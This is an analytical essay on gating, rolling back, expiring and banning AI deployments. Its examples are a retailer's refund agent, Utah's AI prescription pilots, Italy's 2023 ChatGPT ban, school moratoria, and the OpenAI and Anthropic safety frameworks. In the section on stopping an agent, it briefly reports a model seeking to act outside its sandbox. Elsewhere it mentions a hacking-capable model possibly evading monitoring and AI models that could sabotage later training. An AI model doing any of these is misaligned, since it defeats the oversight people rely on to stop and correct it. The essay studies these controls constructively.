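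The requirement of no missed hard stops is a weak check because the rule applies to only some patients. If five of the first 100 are pregnant and the system blocks all five, that is good evidence only that the miss rate is below 45%. Testers should also try the rule on thousands of invented patients, which puts no one at risk.

A physician's agreement also doesn't show that the AI is right, because a physician who sees the AI's suggestion first may go along with it. Some of the physicians have ties to the company. For example, Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team overseeing the pilot. The state uses outside auditors and academic health organisations to review records of the AI's decisions, which should help if the reviewers judge cases without seeing the AI's answers.

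### Gates in the prescription refill pilots

Utah's older pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI system renew prescriptions that a physician has already written, and it has drawn more criticism. Its original rule let the system advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The refill pilots cover between about 20 and 200 drugs each, and for a list of 200, that averages barely more than one prescription per drug. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions of its own. This is an improvement because success with blood pressure tablets is poor evidence about antidepressants.

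Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after five months, physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals Doctronic's system recommended. The pilot was still in its first phase, the sample was small, and the physicians were Doctronic's own. In one pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has set gates of more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

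In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The next day, the state declined to suspend the pilot. It wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must show the system is safe before the second phase, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its benchmarks.

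The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the staged design because human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. This happens in any rollout that ends in general use, but the objection is strongest where a gate is easy to pass and no measurable condition would bring the reviewers back. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, viewed the safeguards more favourably but noted that there was little information about how well the system worked and no plan for an independent evaluation (Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). Utah has since begun an independent review.

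### What a rollback can't undo

Rolling back an agent doesn't undo the mistakes it has already made, whereas rolling back a faulty web page mostly ends the problem because the next visitor sees the old page. Restoring last month's refund agent doesn't recover a payment that the newer version made in error, or stop a customer from having read an email that accused them of fraud.

Corrupted records can be worse, because other systems act on them. Suppose the agent wrongly marks 30 customers as fraudsters, and the ordering system rejects their orders for a week. Correcting the 30 records takes minutes, but the retailer also has to find the rejected orders. Restoring the whole database from a backup instead would erase a week of correct changes.

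For actions like these, the retailer needs compensating actions, which are new actions that offset the effects of old ones:

| Mistake | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refund too small | Pay the difference | A delay for the customer |
| Refund too large | Ask for the money back, or write it off | Usually most of the loss |
| Refund to the wrong person | Pay the right person as well | The first payment |
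| False message | Send a correction and an apology | Whatever the customer did in between |
| Corrupted record | Correct it and trace which systems used it | Decisions nobody can trace |

The retailer should write these down before the agent starts, and someone other than the faulty agent should carry them out. Compensation can also go wrong if two clerks correct the same underpayment, because the customer then gets the difference twice. The retailer can prevent this by giving each correction a reference number that the payment system accepts only once.

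A delay can make an action reversible for a while. If the payment system holds the agent's refunds until the evening, staff who find a fault at 3 p.m. can cancel that day's refunds before any money leaves. Most customers probably won't notice waiting a few hours longer.

Where neither delay nor compensation works, the evidence has to come before the action. Utah's FAQ applies this reasoning to medicine. The office is less willing to test a use at all when its harms are harder to undo, which is partly why Nolla's system is allowed to prescribe creams but not tablets.

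### Stopping the agent

The agent has to stop before anyone can repair the damage, and an obstacle might not stop it. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in. Its model for long tasks often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. A stopping system should therefore act from outside the agent, cutting off its passwords and payment access and canceling any queued work.

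How quickly a reversal must take effect depends on how fast the agent acts. OpenAI allows its staff 30 minutes to disprove a serious alert, and in that time an agent that sends one payment a second could send 1,800. A retailer can limit the damage without faster staff by setting its payment system to refuse more than 20 agent refunds in any hour. With a limit of $200 per refund, the retailer then loses at most $4,000 an hour, even if every refund is wrong.

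A restart can also happen in stages. When OpenAI began moving its paused Astra work to more secure environments, it put safety and alignment work first. The retailer could likewise restart refunds for lost parcels, which are simple to check, before refunds for damaged goods.

### Keeping a manual process to return to

A rollback trigger can restore human approval only if enough people are available to do it. In Utah's final stage, physicians may be auditing only 10% of prescriptions. If a severe adverse event then brings back full review, they will immediately have ten times as many reviews to do, or twenty times as many if two physicians must approve each prescription, as in the first stage. Patients will have to wait unless the company has enough physicians available.

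Losing the staff also changes which decision is best. Under the earlier formula, a switching cost of $10,000 means the retailer should stop the agent at an error rate above 2.5%. Suppose it dismisses the refund team, and hiring and training a new one raises the cost to $40,000. With 10,000 refunds to come, the threshold becomes

> ($4 + $4) / $200 = 4%

The agent is no better than before, but the retailer now has to accept a 3.5% error rate because switching back is too expensive. That costs it $30,000 over the period, compared with $10,000 if it could still switch back cheaply.

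If there is a 1 in 10 chance of such a fault, keeping the team ready is worth about $2,000 over the period. That is too little to keep a group of clerks idle, but it might cover having staff continue to handle one refund in ten, chosen at random. This would keep them in practice and give the retailer a current human error rate to compare with the agent's. For an agent whose failure could hurt people, the retailer should be willing to spend far more.

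The retailer can test the arrangement with a drill. On a quiet weekday, without warning the staff, it withdraws the agent's permission and measures how long the agent's refunds keep going out and how large the backlog is by evening. It should also have the agent attempt a $1 refund after the stop, because a permission that looks withdrawn on a settings page may still work. The drill should be part of the gate before general use, while staff still handle three quarters of refunds and a failure would be easy to manage.

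### Two operators that changed course

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, saying it had not properly considered everything relevant to the business when it assessed whether it needed the jobs.

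That explanation describes a mistake in the original decision, which is different from a trigger having been met. The bank could have tied the job cuts to a gate:

> The 45 jobs end only after staff have answered at least 2,000 fewer calls a week than last year for 12 weeks in a row, with no overtime and no team leaders answering calls.

The bank could have kept the bot running the whole time. The job cuts needed the stricter gate because they would have been hard to undo.

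OpenAI's pause of its model for long tasks was different because no threshold on its existing tests would have caught the failures. The company could also pause access without rehiring anyone first.

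## What do expiry dates add to permissions and bans?

The refund agent's permission ends on July 2, 2027, unless the finance director renews it. The decision record already has triggers for high error rates, large daily payouts and late results, so the date may look unnecessary.

But those triggers only work if people do their jobs. Suppose the analyst who draws the weekly sample leaves in February, and the replacement keeps checking refunds from an old list. The reports arrive on time and the error rates look fine, so no trigger fires. Without an expiry date, the agent could keep running for years, because stopping it requires someone to notice the mistake. If the permission expires in July, the finance director has to sign a renewal to keep the agent running, which is a good moment to ask where the error rates come from.

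The expiry date also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the agent. The retailer can't demand such proof every week because weekly samples of 400 refunds are too small, but staff will have checked about 2,500 refunds by the end of June. Finding 49 errors or fewer among them would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2.5%. An agent with a true error rate of 1.5% would fail this test only about 3% of the time.

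The record says nothing about what the finance director needs to see before renewing. It could add:

> The finance director may renew the permission for six months if staff have found no more than 49 errors in the 2,500 refunds checked since January, and no more than 10 in the latest 400. Before the renewal, someone outside the finance team must compare 50 of the checked refunds with the payment company's records. If any weekly checks are missing, the finance director may extend the permission once, for four weeks, while staff complete them.

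The limit on the latest 400 checks is meant to catch a recent fault. If the supplier changes the model in early April, only about 1,200 checks apply to the version in use, and the overall limit falls to 20 errors.

### How long a permission should last

A short permission catches hidden faults sooner but needs more reviews. Let R be the cost of a renewal review, T the number of weeks between reviews, λ the chance per week that a fault begins which the triggers miss, and h what such a fault costs per week. A fault starts, on average, halfway between two reviews, so it runs for T/2 weeks. The weekly cost is then roughly

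> R/T + λhT/2

which is lowest when

> T = √(2R / λh)

Suppose a review at expiry costs $2,000, and a hidden fault begins about once in 200 weeks and costs $500 a week until a review finds it. The cheapest expiry period is 40 weeks, which costs an average of $100 a week in reviews and faults. The average is $109 for six months and $103 for a year, so the exact choice within that range hardly matters, but a four-week period would cost $505 a week. If a hidden fault cost $2,000 a week, the cheapest period would be 20 weeks.

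The formula assumes that the review finds the fault. If the finance director signs without looking, the retailer gets almost nothing from the date.

### How often renewal becomes routine

Legislatures have used sunset clauses for decades, and most of what they review survives. In Texas, most state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature renews them. By the state sunset commission's own count, the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged about 50 others after several hundred reviews since 1977. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new date.

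The European Medicines Agency can recommend a conditional authorisation for a drug while the company is still gathering evidence. The authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. According to the agency's review of the first ten years, 30 drugs received conditional authorisation and regulators revoked none. Eleven moved to full authorisation, companies withdrew two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional.

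A high renewal rate doesn't prove that nobody looked at the evidence. If the original decisions were good, most deserve renewal. Texas also often changes how an agency works as a condition of keeping it. But reviews are expensive, which tempts people to skimp on them. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that 36 American states had adopted sunset laws and about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them.

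Some sunset clauses matter little. A bill on AI in schools from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would repeal its own provisions in 2031, but little would be left to expire by then, because the working group it sets up has to report by the start of 2027 and then dissolve.

If a retailer with 20 agents lets all their permissions expire in the same week, renewing them could easily become a formality. The retailer should spread out the expiry dates and set none for agents that only look things up.

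### Drugs approved before the final evidence

In the United States, a similar early drug approval has no expiry date. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious illnesses based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better, but it can keep selling the drug even if the trial is late.

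In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department looked at 104 of these approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials. In 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the government's main health insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs whose trials were overdue.

Even a negative result could take years to have an effect. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the company contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

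Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 29 had full approval, 10 were off the market and 7 were still unresolved. Only 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial, so at least nine had gained full approval without showing either.

Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022. The agency can now require a company to have the confirmatory trial under way before approval, and it can withdraw a drug through a faster procedure. Companies must also report their progress every six months. But an approval still continues until the FDA acts.

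A company with accelerated approval earns money while its trial is unfinished, so it has little financial reason to hurry. An expiry date would make delay expensive for the company, but it could also take an effective drug away from dying patients because a trial of a rare cancer couldn't find enough participants. That may be why European regulators, whose approvals expire each year, keep renewing them. The choice is much easier for refunds, because if the evidence is late, staff just go back to approving them.

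### Italy's conditions for ChatGPT

Someone also has to supply the evidence that would end a ban. In Italy in 2023, the company under the ban had to provide it.

On March 20, 2023, a data breach affected ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* (Privacy Laws & Business). Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI stopped offering ChatGPT there (The Decoder, 2023). ChatGPT was a chatbot at the time, not an agent, but the terms for lifting the ban would also suit an agent.

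The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), an order it issued after talks with the company, listed nine measures. Seven were due by April 30. OpenAI had to:

- publish an explanation of how it used personal data to train its models, and show it to users before they signed up (two measures);
- let people object to this use of their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT (two measures);
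- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- ask users their age and turn away minors.

The Garante would suspend the ban from the day OpenAI met all seven measures, and "only in that case", according to its press release *ChatGPT*. The other two measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a public information campaign by May 15 and submit a plan for properly verifying ages by May 31. The Garante kept the right to step in again if OpenAI carried out the measures badly.

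The Garante restored access on April 28, citing the changes OpenAI had made, as ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported. The ban lasted only 29 days partly because OpenAI could produce the evidence without Italian users. Most of the measures involved publishing something or adding a form to a website, so the Garante could check them by looking. OpenAI also had a reason to hurry that drug companies lack, because it was shut out of the country until it finished.

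Measures that are easy to check don't always achieve much. The age check relied on whatever age the user typed in, so a 12-year-old could pass it by lying.

The Garante could no longer use the ban to enforce the two later measures. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for several alleged violations, including a failure to carry out the information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled that decision in March 2026, because responsibility for OpenAI had passed to Ireland's regulator before the Garante issued the fine. According to PPC Land, the court did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with data protection law. Anyone lifting a ban should therefore make the measures they care most about due before the ban ends.

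### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, citing "negative impacts on student learning" and doubts about safety and accuracy. Chalkbeat's report mentioned no expiry date or test for lifting the block, but said schools could request access to study the technology. Officials were already looking for suitable "guardrails" by February, according to City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023).

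In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, announced a change of approach. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential. The city had consulted technology companies and teachers who were already using AI, including some at a Queens middle school where students checked whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate. Exceptions to the block presumably helped, because they let teachers try the tool while the block was in force. But Banks gave no measurements of learning, and teachers who choose to use a new tool are likely to be enthusiastic about it.

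In September 2026 the city imposed a broader ban. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a one-year moratorium on the use of generative AI, which produces text or images on request, by nearly 600,000 students from preschool to eighth grade. Up to 50,000 high school students may use one of five AI tools in supervised pilots. A coalition of teachers, parents, students and others will assess the moratorium and the pilots.

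In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), the mayor called the ban "by design a finite one-year policy" and said the city would extend or amend it depending on results. He did not specify which results would decide that. Parents and advocates had asked for two years.

Los Angeles blocked generative AI on school devices for about 378,000 students at almost the same time. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior staff imposed the ban on their own authority and that school board members learned of it at a committee meeting. The article describes the ban as lasting for the current school year, but also reports that staff told the board it would apply "until further notice". A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the ban covered 2026–27 while the district reviewed how students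 use AI and what safeguards they need.

| Ban | When it ends | Evidence required to lift it | Source of new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, March 2023 | When OpenAI meets seven conditions | The seven measures | Changes made by OpenAI |
| New York, January 2023 | No date reported | None reported | Schools that asked for access |
| New York, September 2026 | After one school year, unless extended | None stated | High school pilots and a report due in April 2027 |
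| Los Angeles, September 2026 | After one school year, or "until further notice" | None stated | Committee recommendations and a survey |

The end date makes this ban better than New York's 2023 block, but the city could extend it in 2027 whatever the pilots find. A longer ban can outlast the models it was meant to stop. Chicago school board candidates have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). A three-year ban imposed in September 2023 would have ended in September 2026, by which time students would have been using very different models.

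A school ban could also end for reasons unrelated to learning. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that Google plans to bar schools from its search engine unless they opt in to AI, and that the Los Angeles school district is reviewing the plan. If the district opted in because teachers need a search engine, the reversal would provide no evidence on whether AI helps students learn.

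### When a ban blocks its own evidence

New York's mayor justified the moratorium partly by the lack of independent studies showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school children. That suggests a reversal condition, since a good independent study could change the decision. But the moratorium largely prevents the city from running such a study in its own classrooms.

The high school pilots are a poor substitute, because a tool that helps a 16-year-old write an essay may do nothing for a 9-year-old. Schools apply to take part, so the keenest ones may be overrepresented. Use is also light. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says students in one pilot will use Quill, a reading and writing tool, for 15 minutes a week, which comes to about seven hours by the end of March. If the April report finds no effect, critics and supporters of AI can still disagree about whether AI is useless or the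 trial was too small.

Los Angeles has no student pilots. *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* (Yu, 2026) reports that the district will survey parents, students and staff. A survey measures what people think of AI, not what students learn from it. The ban also doesn't allow a reliable comparison with students who don't use AI, because students can still use it on their own devices. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale) notes that the district cannot prevent this unless they sign in with a school account.

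New York could have asked middle schools to volunteer and randomly chosen half of the volunteers to use one supervised tool for a term. One objection is that children shouldn't be experimental subjects, an argument the state legislator Robert Carroll made in defense of the moratorium. A small trial with parents' consent partly answers that objection, but a city may still reasonably decide against one. It should then say so, and stop telling parents that its own results will decide whether the ban continues.

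A retailer has more options, because a draft refund harms nobody. It can test the agent in a sandbox, a copy of its systems with no real money. Engineers could run 10,000 invented returns there overnight, including attempted fraud, but invented customers only do what the engineers thought of. A limited trial with real customers also tests the agent on behavior the engineers missed. If the retailer caps each refund at $20, an agent with a 10% error rate would lose at most $800 over 400 refunds. A regulator can allow a limited trial of an activity the law otherwise forbids, as Utah did for AI prescriptions.

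### A refusal that lapses into a trial

The evidence needed to justify a trial can be much weaker than the evidence needed to grant a permission. Suppose an agent with a 1% error rate would save the retailer $2 on each of 20,000 refunds a year. After the $10,000 switching cost, that is worth $30,000 in the first year. A trial on 400 drafts costs $2,000 in staff time, and such an agent would make five or fewer errors, and so pass, about 79% of the time. The trial is worth running if the chance that the agent is this good exceeds

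> $2,000 / (0.79 × $30,000) ≈ 8%

This ignores the very small chance that a bad agent passes. So the retailer should test a new version if it thinks there is even a 1 in 10 chance that the version is good enough.

Suppose the agent had failed its first trial, with 18 errors in 400 drafts, and the retailer had turned it down. The refusal could read:

> From January 4, 2027, the agent may not issue refunds, because staff found 18 errors in 400 drafts in November 2026. A new trial must start within 30 days if the supplier shows that a new version decides at least 15 of those 18 cases correctly, or if another retailer with similar return rules shares records of 1,000 independently checked refunds with no more than 15 errors. The head of customer service must ask for this evidence every three months, and the supplier must produce it at its own expense. In the trial, the agent drafts 400 refunds,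 and staff decide the same cases without seeing its answers. If the agent makes five or fewer errors, it may then issue refunds with staff approval. The ban expires on July 2, 2027, and a new trial starts on the next working day unless the finance director has renewed the ban. A renewal lasts six months and must cite a trial from the previous three months that the agent failed.

The supplier could adjust its agent to pass those 18 cases without making it better at others. That matters less than it would for a permission, because passing earns only a trial on refunds the supplier hasn't seen.

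The supplier pays for the preliminary evidence because it wants the sale. Retailer staff judge the trial because the supplier has an interest in the result. If the supplier and the staff both forget about the refusal, the retailer spends $2,000 on a trial in July, and the agent still can't pay anyone.

### When an automatic lapse is dangerous

A ban shouldn't expire automatically if a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose a law forbids agents to order synthetic DNA without a human check, and the ban expires after five years. If legislators don't renew it because they are busy with a budget dispute, the ban ends even though no one has shown that the agents are safe.

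Safety rules can expire despite broad support for keeping them. In July 2023 the US government's authority to enforce anti-terrorism standards at about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites ran out. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but an objection in the Senate blocked quick passage.

A ban of this kind should continue until someone produces the evidence to lift it. Because it could then remain after the reasons for it no longer apply, whoever is in charge should have to answer any application for a trial within a set time, say 90 days, and publish the reasons for a refusal. This forces a decision without letting the ban lapse through inaction.

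Letting a permission lapse can also do harm if people have come to depend on the agent. A hospital that uses one to watch for dangerous drug combinations could lose those warnings overnight because a manager forgot to sign a form. The hospital should set the renewal deadline a month before the permission ends and have pharmacists ready to take over the checks.

The refund agent's expiry date, July 2, 2027, is badly timed because it is the Friday before the Independence Day weekend, when the retailer may have few staff available to approve refunds by hand. Tuesday, July 13, would be better. A later date loosens the condition, so the head of technology would have to sign the change too.

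## What have AI developers promised to do at a threshold?

The retailer can move its expiry date with two signatures, but it has no say over which models its supplier releases or what limits come with them. Developers publish their conditions for those decisions in safety frameworks, which are policies that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs.

### From a test score to a decision

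OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls the first dangerous level of capability High. A model reaches this level if it could give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests covering five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to releasing the weapon. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker would look for ways around refusals. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold.

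A high score goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group for review and doesn't trigger safeguards automatically. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The group can decide whether the model has reached the level, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. If the model is at High, a second report describes the safeguards and how well they work, and the group recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

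Under the refund agent's decision record, an eleventh error restores staff approval regardless of what anyone thinks about the error, whereas OpenAI's scores only start a discussion. OpenAI's approach is defensible for an ability that no single test measures well, but an outsider who saw the scores couldn't tell what the company had to do next.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, by which it means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

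| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses connected equipment to make a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
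| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research better than any human scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. For self-improvement, High requires only the security controls, because OpenAI treats that level mainly as a warning to prepare for the next. For cybersecurity, High requires both, plus safeguards against the model itself before large-scale use inside the company, because a model that is good at hacking might get past OpenAI's own monitoring.

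At the Critical threshold, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard when it published the rule. The rule has some force because OpenAI must stop if it doesn't know what would be safe enough. But OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it, and nothing in the framework prevents it from setting an easy one.

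*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, welcomes the framework's attention to models that misbehave during internal use at the company. It also says the framework is not "much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. The refund agent's record would have the same weakness if it required errors to be "sufficiently rare".

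In 2025 OpenAI also moved political persuasion out of the framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, so someone who reads only the better-known framework would miss some of the risks OpenAI assesses.

OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it decided that Astra might have reached that level, and eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

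### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set stricter safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models.

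Even modest rules were hard to follow exactly in the first year. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses. One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the policy required tests to show that models were still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, but the tests were not designed to do so. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking.

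Version 2.0, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. This gave Anthropic more freedom in how it tested but put the burden of proof on the company. The policy still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic gave up its promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below.

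These versions already had an escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This condition was much easier to meet, because an ordinary competitor that released models carelessly could satisfy it but would hardly count as an extreme emergency.

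In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause and made its remaining commitments to delay depend on what its competitors were doing. Competitors' actions had previously been grounds for an exception.

### What Anthropic now plans, and what it recommends

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

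| If a model could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections at least as strong as they are | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply those protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, which probably requires much stronger security against theft |
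| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test models for misbehaviour, and get an outside review | A strong argument that no user, employee, government or AI model will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

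Anthropic expects, but won't guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations in the first and third rows. It makes no such prediction for the other two. The gap between recommendation and plan is widest in the last row, where the recommendation would mean protecting a model from the world's most capable governments, while the company mainly plans to do research, keep records and report what it finds.

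Two new documents partly replace the old promises. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. In February 2026, for example, it set itself a deadline of January 1, 2027 to be able to find ways around its own protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties run over nearly five months. Such a goal is more useful than a promise to improve testing because it is specific enough to show whether Anthropic missed it, but missing it would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing anything.

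The other document is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve it. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report. This resembles the retailer's $2,500 override, in that Anthropic can still use the argument but has to do more to get it approved.

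### When Anthropic must delay

An appendix to the policy contains the only circumstances in which Anthropic commits itself to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold in the last row above, which Anthropic has redefined more than once. What it must do then depends on what it knows about other developers:

| What Anthropic knows | Must it delay? |
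|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, and its safeguards are weak | No |
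| Too little to say which of these is true | It uses its best judgement |

Anthropic also makes a milder commitment. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Anthropic promises least in the third row, the most dangerous of these situations, because it thinks stopping alone would do little good there. In the first row, the problem is that a competitor can end the delay by catching up. If Anthropic had an eight-month lead and needed a year to contain the risk, the commitment would expire within eight months, with at least a third of the work still to do.

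The duty to delay in the first row also begins only once there is clear evidence of a lead. Developers keep much of their progress secret, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. In that world, clear evidence that nobody else is close will be rare. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alerts has the opposite default, which is to pause when in doubt. Anthropic could do something similar:

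> We will consider ourselves in the lead unless another developer has released a model, or shown one to an independent tester, that comes within six months of ours on three named tests. While we are in the lead, we will not release a highly capable model until outside reviewers have accepted our argument that it is safe.

This version would sometimes hold Anthropic back even though a secretive competitor was level with it. But competitors could fix that by showing their models to a tester, and anyone could check whether the condition applied.

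Anthropic also clarified in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even when it didn't have to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced a six-week delay to its next model, which it might extend "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders can't predict from this freedom when a pause will come, and a company with no policy at all is equally free to pause.

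### Was it right to drop the general commitment?

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it published version 3.0. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory study didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The think tank RAND describes the strictest level on its scale of security for AI models as "currently not possible", and expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

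The main argument, though, is that if Anthropic paused while other developers continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Whether that justifies carrying on depends on how much a pause would change the others' behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its competitors together add four. A pause then lowers the total only if the competitors' contribution rises by less than one point. If it rises to six, because nobody is left to set an example or find the flaws, the total goes up from five to six. If it rises only to 4.5, the total falls to 4.5. Anthropic gave no estimate of this effect in the announcement or the policy, so it's hard to know whether it thinks a pause would raise or lower the total.

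Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Version 2.0 already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor created serious risks without equivalent safeguards. Because that clause addressed much of the same concern, the competitor argument is a weak reason for dropping the general commitment. The stronger reason is that some of the safeguards may be unachievable. If nobody could build them, a promise to pause until they were in place would require Anthropic to stop indefinitely, and it would probably have broken that promise. Anthropic considered keeping the promise nominally by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which was more honest.

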